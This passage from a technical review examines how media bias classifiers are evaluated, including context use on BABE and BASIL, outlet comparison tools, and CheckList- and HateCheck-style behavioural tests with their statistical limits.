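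Even that gain may owe little to context. The event model found about 100 more biased sentences than plain RoBERTa but also raised about 250 more false alarms. Its d′, which does not depend on the threshold, is 1.09, compared with 1.07 for plain RoBERTa, which sees only the sentence. RoBERTa might have achieved most of the gain by flagging more sentences. These d′ values are rough calculations from averages, and a proper check would need the models' probabilities.

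The error analysis is also mixed. Van den Berg and Markert expected context to help most with long sentences and with politically centrist articles, and it did. F1 rose by 3.7 points on the longest quarter of sentences and by 2.7 points on centrist articles. They also expected larger gains on sentences without subjective words, but F1 rose by 1.4 points on those and by 2.3 points on sentences with such words.

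Later models used context in more elaborate ways. *Target-Aware Contextual Political Bias Detection in News* (2023) lists several, including one that considers the roles sentences play in an article. *Modeling Multi-level Context for Informational Bias Detection* (2022) linked sentences that were close in meaning or connected in the discussion, and reported a large improvement over earlier systems on BASIL. Maab and colleagues tested prompted language models in 2024 and, according to *HierBias*, found that context from the whole document consistently improved detection across several model families.

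### What context HierBias could use

*HierBias* attributes much of its F1 of 0.853 on BABE to context. RoBERTa encodes each sentence separately, and a small second network lets the sentences of an article influence one another before the model classifies them. Without that network, F1 fell to 0.831, the same score the paper reports for bias-detector.

The developers also give a mathematical argument for context. If y is the label, s the sentence, C the rest of the article and H the entropy, or amount of uncertainty, then

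H(y | s, C) ≤ H(y | s)

On average, context cannot make an ideal predictor less certain, and relevant context makes it more certain. The developers assume that the context is relevant and describe the result as a reduction in classification error, but their proof concerns cross-entropy loss. Suppose a sentence on its own has a 70% chance of being biased, and reading the whole article changes this to 60% in half of cases and 80% in the other half. Uncertainty falls, but the best answer is still "biased" every time, so the expected number of errors stays the same. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a real model will learn to use the context, as the results with neighbouring sentences on BASIL show.

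A more basic problem is that BABE consists of sentences taken out of their articles. The version on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, links most but not all sentences to their source articles. Most articles contributed only one or two sentences. HierBias improved as its context grew to eight sentences. That much context would require the full articles, but the paper does not mention retrieving them. Adjacent rows of the dataset would be a poor substitute. In the Hugging Face version, for example, a Breitbart sentence about police funding comes just before one from The Federalist about school curriculums.

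Even if a model were given the full articles, a gain on BABE would be weak evidence that it detects bias that depends on context, because the annotators judged each sentence by itself. Context could still improve the model's score indirectly, for example because a sentence is more likely to be loaded when many others in the article are.

The scores for each type of bias don't suggest that context made the difference either. Context should help much more with informational bias than with loaded language, but HierBias's gains over plain RoBERTa were almost the same for every type: 7.1 points for loaded language, 7.0 for framing, 7.4 for informational bias and 6.9 for source restriction. The developers did not report how the score for each type changed when they removed the context network. The "type" column in the Hugging Face version records only left, center or right, so it doesn't explain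 where the labels for type of bias came from.

The result on BASIL is more relevant, because BASIL has complete articles. HierBias scored 0.769 there without training on it, compared with 0.738 for bias-detector. This could reflect a real benefit from context, but the paper does not separate lexical from informational bias.

### Judging the slant of whole articles

In Wessel and colleagues' experiment on definitions, participants gave context bias the highest average rating of the four types, 3.61 out of 6, but agreed only weakly about it. Differences between articles accounted for 44% of the variation in ratings of political bias, but only 10–17% for the other types. Political bias is therefore the most promising of the four for a test on whole articles.

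*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 12,000 news articles, with equal numbers labelled left, center and right. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an accuracy of 48% and a macro F1 of 0.462, followed by GPT-5 with a macro F1 of 0.448. The commercial models chose "center" too often. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

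The same study suggests that the models could recognise an obvious slant. Kennedy and colleagues asked each model to summarise 1,000 articles from a left-wing or right-wing perspective, and Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the summaries. Gemini recognised the intended slant in 95% of Grok 4's left-wing summaries and 83% of its right-wing ones, although Gemini's macro F1 on the original articles was only 0.433. The original articles were probably less openly slanted, but some of their labels may be wrong. Kennedy and colleagues treat the labels as a practical reference, not the definitive truth. They suggest that safety training pushes models towards "center", but did not test this.

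Political direction is also only a rough stand-in for framing. One article could present the fare rise as a burden on commuters and another as a threat to small shops. A model might label both "left", or both "center", though they frame the rise differently.

### Comparing outlets

Omissions and skewed story choices can be detected only by comparing coverage. *What's in the News?* (Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing articles, partly through the text they share, to find which facts each one adds or omits and which sources it uses. The paper presents this as a concept with an example visualisation.

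*Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes a working tool that compares ten large US and British outlets almost in real time. GPT-4o labels each article by topic, political lean and tone, and people review the labels. The tool measures selection by the share of an outlet's articles on each topic. If one outlet devotes 9 of its 60 local stories to bus fares and another devotes 3 of 60, the shares are 15% and 5%. For framing, the tool uses lean, on a five-point scale from Democrat to Republican, and tone, from very negative to very positive. Tone would distinguish a report that a fare rise costs commuters $100 a year from a report that the rise keeps night buses running, but it would not distinguish between two negative reports about different victims.

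The tool also groups articles about the same event, lists the most important facts and shows which outlets mention each one. This could reveal the missing sentence about free travel for children, but only if at least one of the ten outlets had reported it. Not every omission is biased, since a short report has to leave most things out.

Wang and colleagues argue that news coverage has no known "true" value to measure bias against, so they look for differences between outlets. This is reasonable, but the results then depend on which outlets are compared. They evaluated the tool mainly through interviews with 13 experts and a survey of 150 news readers. People found it useful, but these methods don't measure how accurately it finds omissions. The reviewers also saw GPT-4o's answers before judging them, which could have made them more likely to agree.

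Comparisons of story choice need a lot of data. To distinguish a 15% share of coverage from a 10% share with 80% power, researchers need roughly 680 articles from each outlet. Many stories are not independent because they follow up on earlier ones, so the number needed is probably higher.

*A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026) also works at the level of outlets, but it predicts their political leaning. It covers about 2,600 outlets and uses their articles, Wikipedia descriptions, links, audiences and similarity to other outlets. A model could get an outlet's leaning right from its audience alone, without any evidence about which stories the outlet ignored.

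### Whether word choice is a good enough proxy

All this takes a lot of work, and less of it would be needed if loaded wording were a reliable sign of other bias. An outlet that uses slanted words might well slant its facts too, and a good sentence-level F1 would then be informative about both.

BASIL's sentence-level data give little support for this. Only 44 of the 448 sentences with lexical bias (9.8%) also contained informational bias, compared with 15.6% of the other sentences. A perfect detector of lexical bias would therefore find only 44 of the 1,221 sentences with informational bias (3.6%).

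A broader measure of wording does slightly better. Van den Berg and Markert counted sentences with at least one strongly subjective word from a standard list, and 18.9% of these had informational bias, compared with 13.7% of the rest. But a program that flagged every sentence with such a word would have an F1 of 0.25 for informational bias, below the 0.27 from flagging all sentences.

A detector can have this weakness and still get a respectable overall score. If lexical and informational bias both count as "biased", BASIL has 1,625 biased sentences. A detector that found every lexical case and no others would miss 1,177 of them, but its macro F1 would still be 0.67, because it would label all the neutral sentences correctly. The best model that Fahs and colleagues trained on BABE scored 0.70 on BASIL, so its score alone doesn't show whether it can detect informational bias at all. Fahs and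 colleagues suggest testing on the lexical passages separately, which would help answer this.

Sentence-level F1 can still measure some informational bias if the labels cover it. Almost half of the informational bias in BASIL is in quotations, where a slanted opinion may be visible in the sentence itself. BABE may contain some informational bias too, despite its focus on wording. One of its biased sentences, from a Fox News story about Joaquin Phoenix, mentions that other celebrities had flown to a climate conference by private jet, but its list of biased words is empty. Researchers could count such sentences and score them separately, but this would not reveal omitted facts or stories.

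Wording might work better as a proxy for comparing outlets, where errors on individual sentences could average out. In BASIL, though, the Huffington Post had about 25% more lexical bias per sentence than the New York Times but only 2% more informational bias. BASIL covers only three outlets, which is too few to show whether the proxy works. The proxy would become less reliable if newsrooms used it to check their own work, because an editor could improve a story's score by removing loaded words without changing which facts it included.

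## How CheckList tests a language model's behaviour

Scores for each type of bias show where a classifier makes mistakes, but not which parts of the text led to its answers. A classifier with high recall on loaded sentences may depend on the loaded words or on a spurious cue such as a politician's name. Researchers can find out by testing each behaviour separately, using sentences written or altered to check, for example, whether replacing the name changes the answer.

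BABE's developers recommended CheckList in 2021. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the method from software engineering, where testers often check a program's outputs without looking at its code. CheckList therefore also works on commercial systems whose inner workings are secret. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral), recognising duplicate questions and reading comprehension.

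### Abilities, test types and templates

A tester starts with a grid in which each row is an ability the model should have. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, names of people and places, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (working out who "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logical consistency. Testers should add any others that matter for their task.

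The columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test (MFT) is a set of simple cases with clear labels that check one ability. An invariance test (INV) changes the input in a way that should not affect the prediction. A directional expectation test (DIR) changes the input in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction. The tester fills each cell with one or more tests, where that makes sense, and runs the model on them. Each test produces a failure rate, the share of its cases on which the model does not behave as expected.

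The table shows one test of each type, with failure rates for Google's sentiment service in late 2019.

| Ability and test type | Example | Expected result | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, MFT | "I didn't love the flight." | Negative | 76.4% |
| Names, INV | In a tweet asking JetBlue to fly somewhere new, "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | Same prediction as before | 20.8% |
| Vocabulary, DIR | "You are lame." added to the end of a complaint to an airline | No more positive than before | 34.6% |

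Testers rarely write every case by hand. The negation example comes from a template with gaps for a negation, a positive verb and a noun. The software fills the gaps with every combination of words from three lists, so five negations, ten verbs and twenty nouns would produce 1,000 sentences. A language model can suggest words for the lists. For "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa suggested words such as "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative.

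A failure rate depends on the templates and words the tester chose, so it doesn't estimate how often a model will be wrong in use. A model that mishandles one sentence from a template will probably mishandle many of the others, so a test with 1,000 cases may amount to only a few independent observations.

### Why INV and DIR tests need no labels

In an MFT, the tester supplies the reference labels by writing the template, since any sentence of the form "I didn't love the flight" is negative. INV and DIR tests need no reference labels, because they compare a model's answers with each other. If x is the original text, x′ the altered text, f the predicted label and s the model's positivity score, the two tests in the table require

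INV: f(x′) = f(x)

DIR: s(x′) ≤ s(x) + 0.1

The 0.1 tolerance allows for small fluctuations. Similarly, in INV tests, a changed label counted as a failure only if the model's probability had also moved by more than 0.1.

If a model calls the tweet about Cuba positive but calls it neutral when "Cuba" is replaced with "Canada", at least one answer is wrong, whatever the tweet's correct label. Researchers can therefore run these tests on any amount of unlabelled text. Software engineers call the technique metamorphic testing, and *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits CheckList with pioneering this kind of behavioural testing for language models.

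A model can be consistent and still be wrong. A program that labelled every text "neutral" with the same score would pass both tests. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how many errors such tests miss. They ran about 560,000 tests of 36 kinds on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using datasets that already had labels. The models failed 18% of the tests on average. The model's original answer was wrong but it passed the test in about 27% of cases, and its original answer was wrong and it failed in about 10%, so the tests missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers. In another 11% of cases, the tests exposed a problem that a labelled test set would have missed because the original answer was right.

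A failed test does not always mean a faulty model. When Cho and colleagues checked 967 failures by hand, only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was the edit to the input. One automatic "typo" turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a person might not recognise. In sentiment analysis, replacing "great" with "superb" may rightly raise the score, even though the words are synonyms. Some other false alarms came from comparing free-text answers automatically, a problem that a classifier with two possible answers does not have.

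Generative models add another complication because they can answer the same question differently each time. Cho and colleagues reran every failed test nine more times. Only 28% failed on all ten runs, and 38% failed on five or fewer. They conclude that this inconsistency is not a major concern, but it is large enough to warrant some caution about failure rates from a single run.

### Negation in reviews and in simple sentences

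CheckList's best-known result concerns BERT and RoBERTa models that Ribeiro and colleagues had fine-tuned on film reviews. On a standard validation set of review sentences, BERT labelled 92.7% correctly and RoBERTa 94.8%. About 18% of the sentences contained negation, and accuracy on those was only slightly lower, at 91.5% for BERT and 93.9% for RoBERTa. A reader could conclude from these figures alone that both models handled negation well.

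The table shows how often they failed on simple invented sentences, along with three commercial services.

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
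| "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty." | 45.4% | 62.4% | 68.0% | 38.8% | 30.0% |

This is probably because natural reviews contain other clues. A model that ignored "not" could still label "It's not original, but it's funny and charming" correctly. The invented sentences remove those clues, so the model has to use the negation. Even a separate accuracy score for sentences with negation, a form of decomposed evaluation, did not reveal the problem.

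The contrast is much sharper for BERT than for RoBERTa, which handled the two simplest forms fairly well. Both models also failed more than 95% of cases like "This aircraft is not private", where the right answer is "neutral", but this is weak evidence about negation because their training data had no neutral class. The change of subject from films to airlines does not explain the other failures, since BERT failed 0.0% and RoBERTa 0.2% of plain sentences such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary".

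All these systems are now old, and the figures are mainly useful for showing that a model can score well on natural text and still have a basic weakness that the score doesn't reveal.

### What testers found with CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues could have chosen tests they expected the models to fail, so it matters whether other people can also find problems by using the method. The researchers tested this in two studies. In the first, they spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service in the table. The team already tested its product on public datasets and on its own collections of difficult cases, including negation. In the session, the team thought of about 30 tests, and there was time to implement about 20. Some covered things the researchers had not considered, such as implicit negation ("I wish it was good") and hashtags like "#IHateYou".

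The team found many bugs it had not known about and said it would adopt the method. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group. The researchers helped write the code, and the lead author worked for Microsoft's research division.

The second study was a controlled trial with 18 people who had at least intermediate experience in language processing. Each had two hours to test a BERT model that recognises duplicate questions, and could use only MFTs. One group received no guidance, another received the list of abilities, and the third received both the list and the template tools. Participants rated the severity of their findings from 1 to 5, and the last row shows how many were rated 3 or higher.

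| Average per person | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the full tools found almost three times as many serious bugs as those with no guidance. With six people in each group, the study is too small to estimate the benefit precisely, but the gap of four bugs is large compared with the reported spreads of 1.2 and 0.9. A new rater who had written no tests gave nearly the same severity ratings overall.

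Most of the gain came from the list, since adding templates multiplied the number of test cases by 40 but raised the number of serious bugs found by only 0.7, a difference that could easily be chance. For a team with little time, deciding what to test may be more useful than generating thousands of sentences. The trial covered only one model and one task, and it could not show whether fixing the bugs would have made the model better in use.

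### HateCheck: tests for a contested construct

Hate speech is harder to test than the sentiment of a sentence like "The food is not poor", which most people agree is not a complaint, because people disagree about what hate speech is, as they do about media bias. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) therefore began *HateCheck* by defining it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. They then chose behaviours to test, which they call functionalities, by reviewing earlier research, including studies of models' errors, and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate.

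Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag counter-speech, in which someone quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Röttger and colleagues therefore included one test for counter-speech that quotes hate and another for counter-speech that refers to it.

HateCheck started with 59 functionalities and kept 29. It excluded anything that required images, other languages or context beyond a single text, and anything without a clear right answer, such as humour, which one interviewee called a value judgement. Of the 29 tests, 18 cover forms of hate and 11 cover harmless texts that resemble hate. Each harmless case differs as little as possible from a hateful one, as "I love immigrants" differs from "I hate immigrants".

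The researchers generated 3,495 of the 3,901 cases from templates, with versions for seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, with five checking each case. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. The researchers removed the other 22 cases and all others made from the same templates, which left 3,728.

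HateCheck reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93, far above BABE's alpha of 0.40, but it removed contested cases before anyone labelled them. It therefore measures only how well a model handles clear cases, and its higher agreement does not mean that hate speech is easier to define than media bias.

The table gives the share of cases that each of four systems labelled correctly. Two are commercial systems, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, and the others are BERT models, each fine-tuned on a different set of tweets.

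| Test | Correct label | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | Hateful | 87.2% | 75.9% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | Not hateful | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Neutral statements that name a group | Not hateful | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100% |
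| Slurs that a group uses for itself | Not hateful | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| All 3,728 cases | | 63.2% | 60.2% | 76.6% | 33.2% |

Perspective flagged every threat, but it also flagged nearly all the sentences that rejected one, so it seems to have relied on violent or hateful phrases regardless of the rest of the sentence. SiftNinja did very well on negated hate only because it flagged almost nothing. Without the paired hateful cases, a tester could have wrongly concluded that it handled negation correctly.

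The two BERT models had almost the same macro F1, 0.708 and 0.703, on held-out tweets from their respective datasets, but they behaved quite differently on HateCheck. The first labelled only 35% of the template cases about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for every other group. The second did worst on cases about disabled people, labelling 37% correctly. Since both models had the same architecture, the training data probably caused the difference.

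### Functional tests on newer models

The method has since spread to other languages and to general-purpose language models. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, and *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts chose which groups the tests covered and checked whether the translated tests made sense, and native speakers validated 13,579 cases. Of the models used without fine-tuning, OpenAI's o3 did best in all four languages, with F1 scores from 0.80 in Thai to 0.89 in Indonesian. Gemma, an open model, beat o3 in Thai and Vietnamese after fine-tuning on labelled social media posts. Before fine-tuning, the models recognised threats and slurs well but struggled with negated hate and were weakest on counter-speech.

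In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four current language models had an overall balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless cases) of 0.953 to 0.966 on the original English tests. Perspective's results from 2020 work out at 0.69. Some of the improvement could come from memorisation, because the test cases have been public for years.

The same study includes what amounts to an invariance test, which changes only the group named in each hateful sentence. This reversed the verdict on 10.5% of the templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. The models' overall scores differ by little more than one percentage point, yet Hy4 is about ten times as likely as MiniMax to treat the same insult differently depending on its target. This difference can have little effect on the overall scores because each template has up to seven versions.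 If one differing verdict out of seven counts as a reversal, a 10.5% reversal rate could come from errors on only 1.5% of the sentences.

Language models still mishandle negation too, at least in questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?". This is in effect a directional test, because a model that answered the first question correctly has to change its answer. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Models were more likely to repeat answers they had been more confident in. Few people would ask such questions, so these rates don't carry over to classifying news, but they do show that a generally capable model can fail a simple test.

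Reclaimed slurs are also still difficult to classify. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems on real uses of three slurs, which members of the affected communities had labelled. None reliably matched those labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities.

Separate tests can also show where changing a model's instructions has an effect. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) gave three small language models definitions of hate speech of varying detail. The effect on overall scores varied between models and datasets. HateCheck's separate tests helped the researchers trace improvements from the more detailed definitions to implicit hate.

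### What these tests cannot show

The commercial sentiment services passed CheckList's simplest fairness test, which used sentences like "I am a black woman" and expected a neutral answer. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail such an easy test. Röttger and colleagues make the same point about HateCheck, which they say has "negative predictive power". It can reveal a model's weaknesses, but passing a test shows only that the model lacks that weakness on the cases tested. They recommend functional tests to supplement held-out data from real use. A model could pass all 29 of HateCheck's tests and still misjudge a joke, or a remark that is hateful only as a reply to another.

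The results also depend on how well people or programs write the tests. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) adapted CheckList's abilities to test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its formula for negation requires the answer to reverse when the question is negated. But its example replaces "common" with "not uncommon" in a question about penguins in Miami, which leaves the meaning almost the same, so a model that answered both questions correctly would fail. The study also used only 50 source texts per task, so a pass rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

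Having a language model write the cases saves labour but can make the tests less precise. Ng and colleagues generated 19,802 extra cases this way and had native speakers check 100 in each language. In the four languages they added, 80% to 91% of the checked cases had the correct label, but only 47% to 70% tested the intended behaviour. Even an accurate failure rate on such cases could therefore measure the wrong ability.

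Ribeiro and colleagues list labelling errors and annotator bias among the problems that CheckList cannot address directly. This limit is especially important for media bias. If five students' idea of bias shaped a classifier's training labels, behavioural tests can show that the classifier applies that idea inconsistently, but not that the idea is wrong. The person who writes an MFT also has to decide which sentences are biased. For INV and DIR tests, the writer instead has to decide whether a change of words leaves the amount of bias the same or moves it in a known direction.

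## CheckList-style tests of media bias classifiers

Three years after BABE's developers recommended CheckList, Wessel and Horych (2024) applied it to media bias in *Beyond the Surface*. They had noticed that a classifier trained on BABE labelled the name "Donald Trump" on its own as biased, with a confidence of 0.531, and "Hillary Clinton" as neutral, with a confidence of 0.809. A name alone has no slant, so the model may have learned to use some names as spurious cues. The example is weak evidence, since 0.531 is close to chance and the model was trained on whole sentences. Wessel and Horych therefore studied a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on BABE more systematically, using an analysis of influential words and one test of each of CheckList's three types.

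### Which words influence the answer

The word analysis used LIME, a program that explains a classifier's answers from its outputs alone. For each sentence that BABE labels biased, LIME made 100 altered copies by deleting or swapping words, ran the classifier on them and fitted a simple formula to the results:

p ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here p is the model's probability that the text is biased, and zᵢ is 1 if word i is still in the copy and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the word's attribution score. Wessel and Horych took the top five scores from each sentence and averaged them for each word, which gave 4,237 words with scores from −0.377 to 0.776.

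Most words had little influence. The highest-scoring words were emotionally charged ones that occurred only once in the dataset, such as "Bizarrely", "Lefty" and "heartlessness". Wessel and Horych suspect that the model depends too much on such words, though they call this result suggestive.

Rare words would probably top the list anyway, because a single score is much more likely to be extreme than an average of twenty. BABE has roughly 2,000 biased sentences, so taking five scores from each gives about 10,000 scores, or two to three per word. Relying on "heartlessness" is also reasonable in a dataset about word choice, whose annotators had to mark this kind of word. It becomes a fault when the model flags the word in a sentence that isn't biased.

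Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, looked for that fault by comparing correct and incorrect flags from bias-detector and DA-RoBERTa, two classifiers trained on BABE. The analysis used SHAP, which estimates a word's influence by adding it to many combinations of the sentence's other words and averaging the changes in the model's probability. The words that most influenced bias-detector were mostly evaluative, whether the flag was right or wrong. DA-RoBERTa's false alarms depended less on evaluative words and more on function words and words about time. This suggests that bias-detector often flags sentences for loaded vocabulary alone, but the analysis covered only 37 false alarms from bias-detector and 12 from DA-RoBERTa.

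Ghosh reports false positive rates of 15.6% and 5.7%, which equal 37/237 and 12/212. The denominators are the numbers of sentences chosen for the word analysis. A false positive rate is usually calculated over all neutral sentences. The paper's accuracy, precision and recall imply a test set of 1,000 sentences, 441 of them neutral, which gives rates of about 8.4% and 2.7%.

Even so, bias-detector made three times as many false alarms as DA-RoBERTa. Ghosh and colleagues had earlier used examples of the models' attention weights to argue that bias-detector was less easily misled by political terms. The later false-alarm counts are a reason to distrust explanations based on a few chosen sentences.

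### Removing names and swapping groups

Wessel and Horych tested the influence of names directly by training a model on part of BABE and testing it with and without named entities (people, places and organisations). Macro F1 was 0.82 with them and 0.79 without. They conclude that the model depends on names to some extent but is fairly robust.

Even this modest conclusion is uncertain, because Wessel and Horych do not make clear whether they deleted the names or left out the sentences that contained them. Deleting a name can leave a broken sentence such as "has embraced the term", which might confuse even a model that had learned nothing about particular politicians. Leaving out sentences would change the test set, and the remaining sentences might simply be harder. Wessel and Horych also call this an MFT, but ordinary news sentences are not the simple, clear cases that such a test needs.

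Their invariance test used templates, such as the biased "[Gender] are too emotional to handle high-pressure jobs" and the neutral "[Politician] held a press conference yesterday to discuss recent policies". They filled the gaps from word lists for three groups in each of seven categories, which produced 1,900 sentences, half of them biased.

| Category | F1 | Lowest-scoring group | Highest-scoring group |
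|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.67 | Skilled trades and manual labour, 0.64 | Services, 0.70 |
| Gender | 0.70 | Male, 0.68 | Female, 0.75 |
| Disability | 0.84 | Sensory, 0.77 | Neurodevelopmental and mental health, 0.86 |
| Religion | 0.86 | Atheism, 0.80 | Christianity and Islam, 0.89 |
| Political affiliation | 0.86 | Right-wing, 0.80 | Left-wing, 0.91 |
| Politicians' names | 0.92 | Socialists, 0.89 | Conservatives, 0.97 |
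| Origin | 0.98 | European, 0.94 | Asian, 1.00 |

Wessel and Horych take the differences between groups as evidence of spurious cues. The largest gap was for political affiliation, where the model did worse on right-wing labels than on left-wing ones. But with politicians' names, it scored highest on conservatives, so the results don't suggest a consistent partisan tilt.

The 1,900 sentences come from only 28 templates, two biased and two neutral for each category, so each template supplies about 68 sentences on average. One template can therefore determine much of a category's score. If the model flagged every sentence from one biased occupation template, missed every sentence from the other and flagged no neutral ones, its F1 for the biased class would be 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67, which is the score it got for occupation. The gap between that score and the 0.98 for origin may therefore depend on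 the wording of a few templates.

The gaps between groups also rest on few cases. If the sentences were spread evenly, each group would have about 90, and the seven-point difference between male and female terms would come from roughly six sentences. Some templates also don't suit every group. "Followers of atheism are intolerant of other faiths" is an odd sentence whether or not it is biased, and atheism had the lowest score among the religion terms.

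A more basic problem is that F1 by group doesn't measure invariance. A model could flag "Men are too emotional to handle high-pressure jobs" but miss "Men are better at math and science than others", and do the reverse for women. It would have the same F1 for both groups even though swapping the gender changed its answer on both templates. CheckList's failure rate would count those changes. For a different task, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) similarly counts how often a language model's vote on a motion changes, and in which direction, when the prompt attributes the motion to a particular party instead of naming none.

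### The quotation test

News reports often quote people who use loaded language. "The fare rise is a disgrace" is biased when a reporter writes it as fact, but a report that the opposition leader called the rise "a disgrace" may be neutral. Wessel and Horych tested whether classifiers make this distinction, using 50 biased and 50 unbiased statements, each presented once on its own and once inside a quotation. They counted all 100 sentences with quotations as neutral.

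| Sentences | Correct label | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased statements | Biased | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| Unbiased statements | Neutral | 46 of 50 | 92% |
| Quotations of unbiased statements | Neutral | 49 of 50 | 98% |
| Quotations of biased statements | Neutral | 24 of 50 | 48% |
| All sentences | | 160 of 200 | 80% |

The paper gives only the four separate percentages, which average (82 + 92 + 98 + 48)/4 = 80%. That looks like a normal result for a classifier trained on BABE, but, as with classifier A in the earlier example, the overall score doesn't show that one group is very weak. If such quotations made up only a tenth of the test set and the other three groups shared the rest equally, accuracy would be 86% and the failure would be even harder to see.

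F1 is a stronger sign of a problem than accuracy. The model made 41 correct flags and raised 4 + 1 + 26 = 31 false alarms, so its precision was 57% and its F1 for the biased class was 0.67. A reader can tell from these figures that the model raised too many false alarms, but not that 26 of the 31 were quotations of biased statements.

Wessel and Horych conclude that the model fails to distinguish quotations from plain statements and relies on simple signals such as negative phrases. Their results support a milder conclusion, because quotation did have an effect. The model flagged 82% of the biased statements when they stood alone and 52% when they were inside quotations.

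That effect may be little more than a higher threshold for flagging any quoted statement. False alarms on unbiased statements also fell from four to one when the statements were quoted. The model's d′, which measures how well it distinguishes biased statements from unbiased ones, was about 2.3 without quotations and 2.1 with them. A phrase like "critics argue" seems to have made the model less likely to flag any statement, though it still responded to the loaded words.

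The sample is also small. The 95% interval for 24 correct answers out of 50 runs from about 35% to 61%, so the true accuracy could be somewhat better than chance or well below it. Accuracy in this group was still clearly lower than in the other three.

The neutral labels are a more serious weakness. All 20 quotations printed in the paper's appendix lack a specific speaker, as in "It is claimed 'immigrants often bring crime to our cities'" and "Critics argue 'atheists have no moral boundaries'". Menzner and Leidner list this practice as a type of bias, ambiguous attribution, because a writer can use it to repeat a slur without taking responsibility. An editor might reasonably call many of these sentences biased, and Wessel and Horych acknowledge that sentences with quotations are sometimes biased. Some of the 26 apparent false alarms could therefore be correct. Attributing each remark to a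 named speaker would make the neutral label easier to defend.

Although they call this a directional test, each sentence has a fixed label, as in an MFT. A directional test would compare each quotation with the same statement on its own and count how often quoting made the model less likely to flag it. The published totals give a range for a stricter measure, which requires the label to change. Of the 41 biased statements that the model flagged on their own, it stopped flagging between 15 and 24 when they were quoted, a pass rate of 37% to 59%.

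Other research makes a weakness of this kind plausible. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could distinguish using harmful language from repeating it to object to it. GPT-4 mistook repetition for use in 20% of replies to hate speech and 23% of replies to misinformation. When the task was to detect the harmful content itself, it wrongly flagged 9% and 10% of these replies. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. A classifier like the one Wessel and Horych tested takes no instructions, so its developers would have to teach it the distinction through training examples.

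The same difficulty affects practical work with classifiers trained on BABE. *Does Welsh media need a review?* used bias-detector to find loaded passages near the names of political parties. The sentence "Plaid criticised the devastating policy" contains a loaded word, but the party Plaid Cymru is the speaker, not the target. A second step used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify the target and remove such cases. Without this step, 33.4% of the flagged mentions would have counted as bias about the wrong party. This shows how often loaded words alone are too little information for a claim about an outlet. It does not retest the quotation result, because a passage can be biased about one party and merely mention another.

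### BiasAdapt: retraining on swapped sentences

If a classifier has learned to associate particular groups with bias, training it on sentences with the groups swapped might break the association. Wessel (2025) tried this with BiasAdapt in *LLM-based Adversarial Dataset Augmentation for Automatic Media Bias Detection*. Wessel used GPT-3.5 to find words in BABE that referred to a gender, origin, religion, political affiliation, occupation or politician, and to suggest replacements from an opposing group. Each new sentence kept the original's label. Adding about three new versions of each sentence increased the dataset from 3,673 sentences to 14,659.

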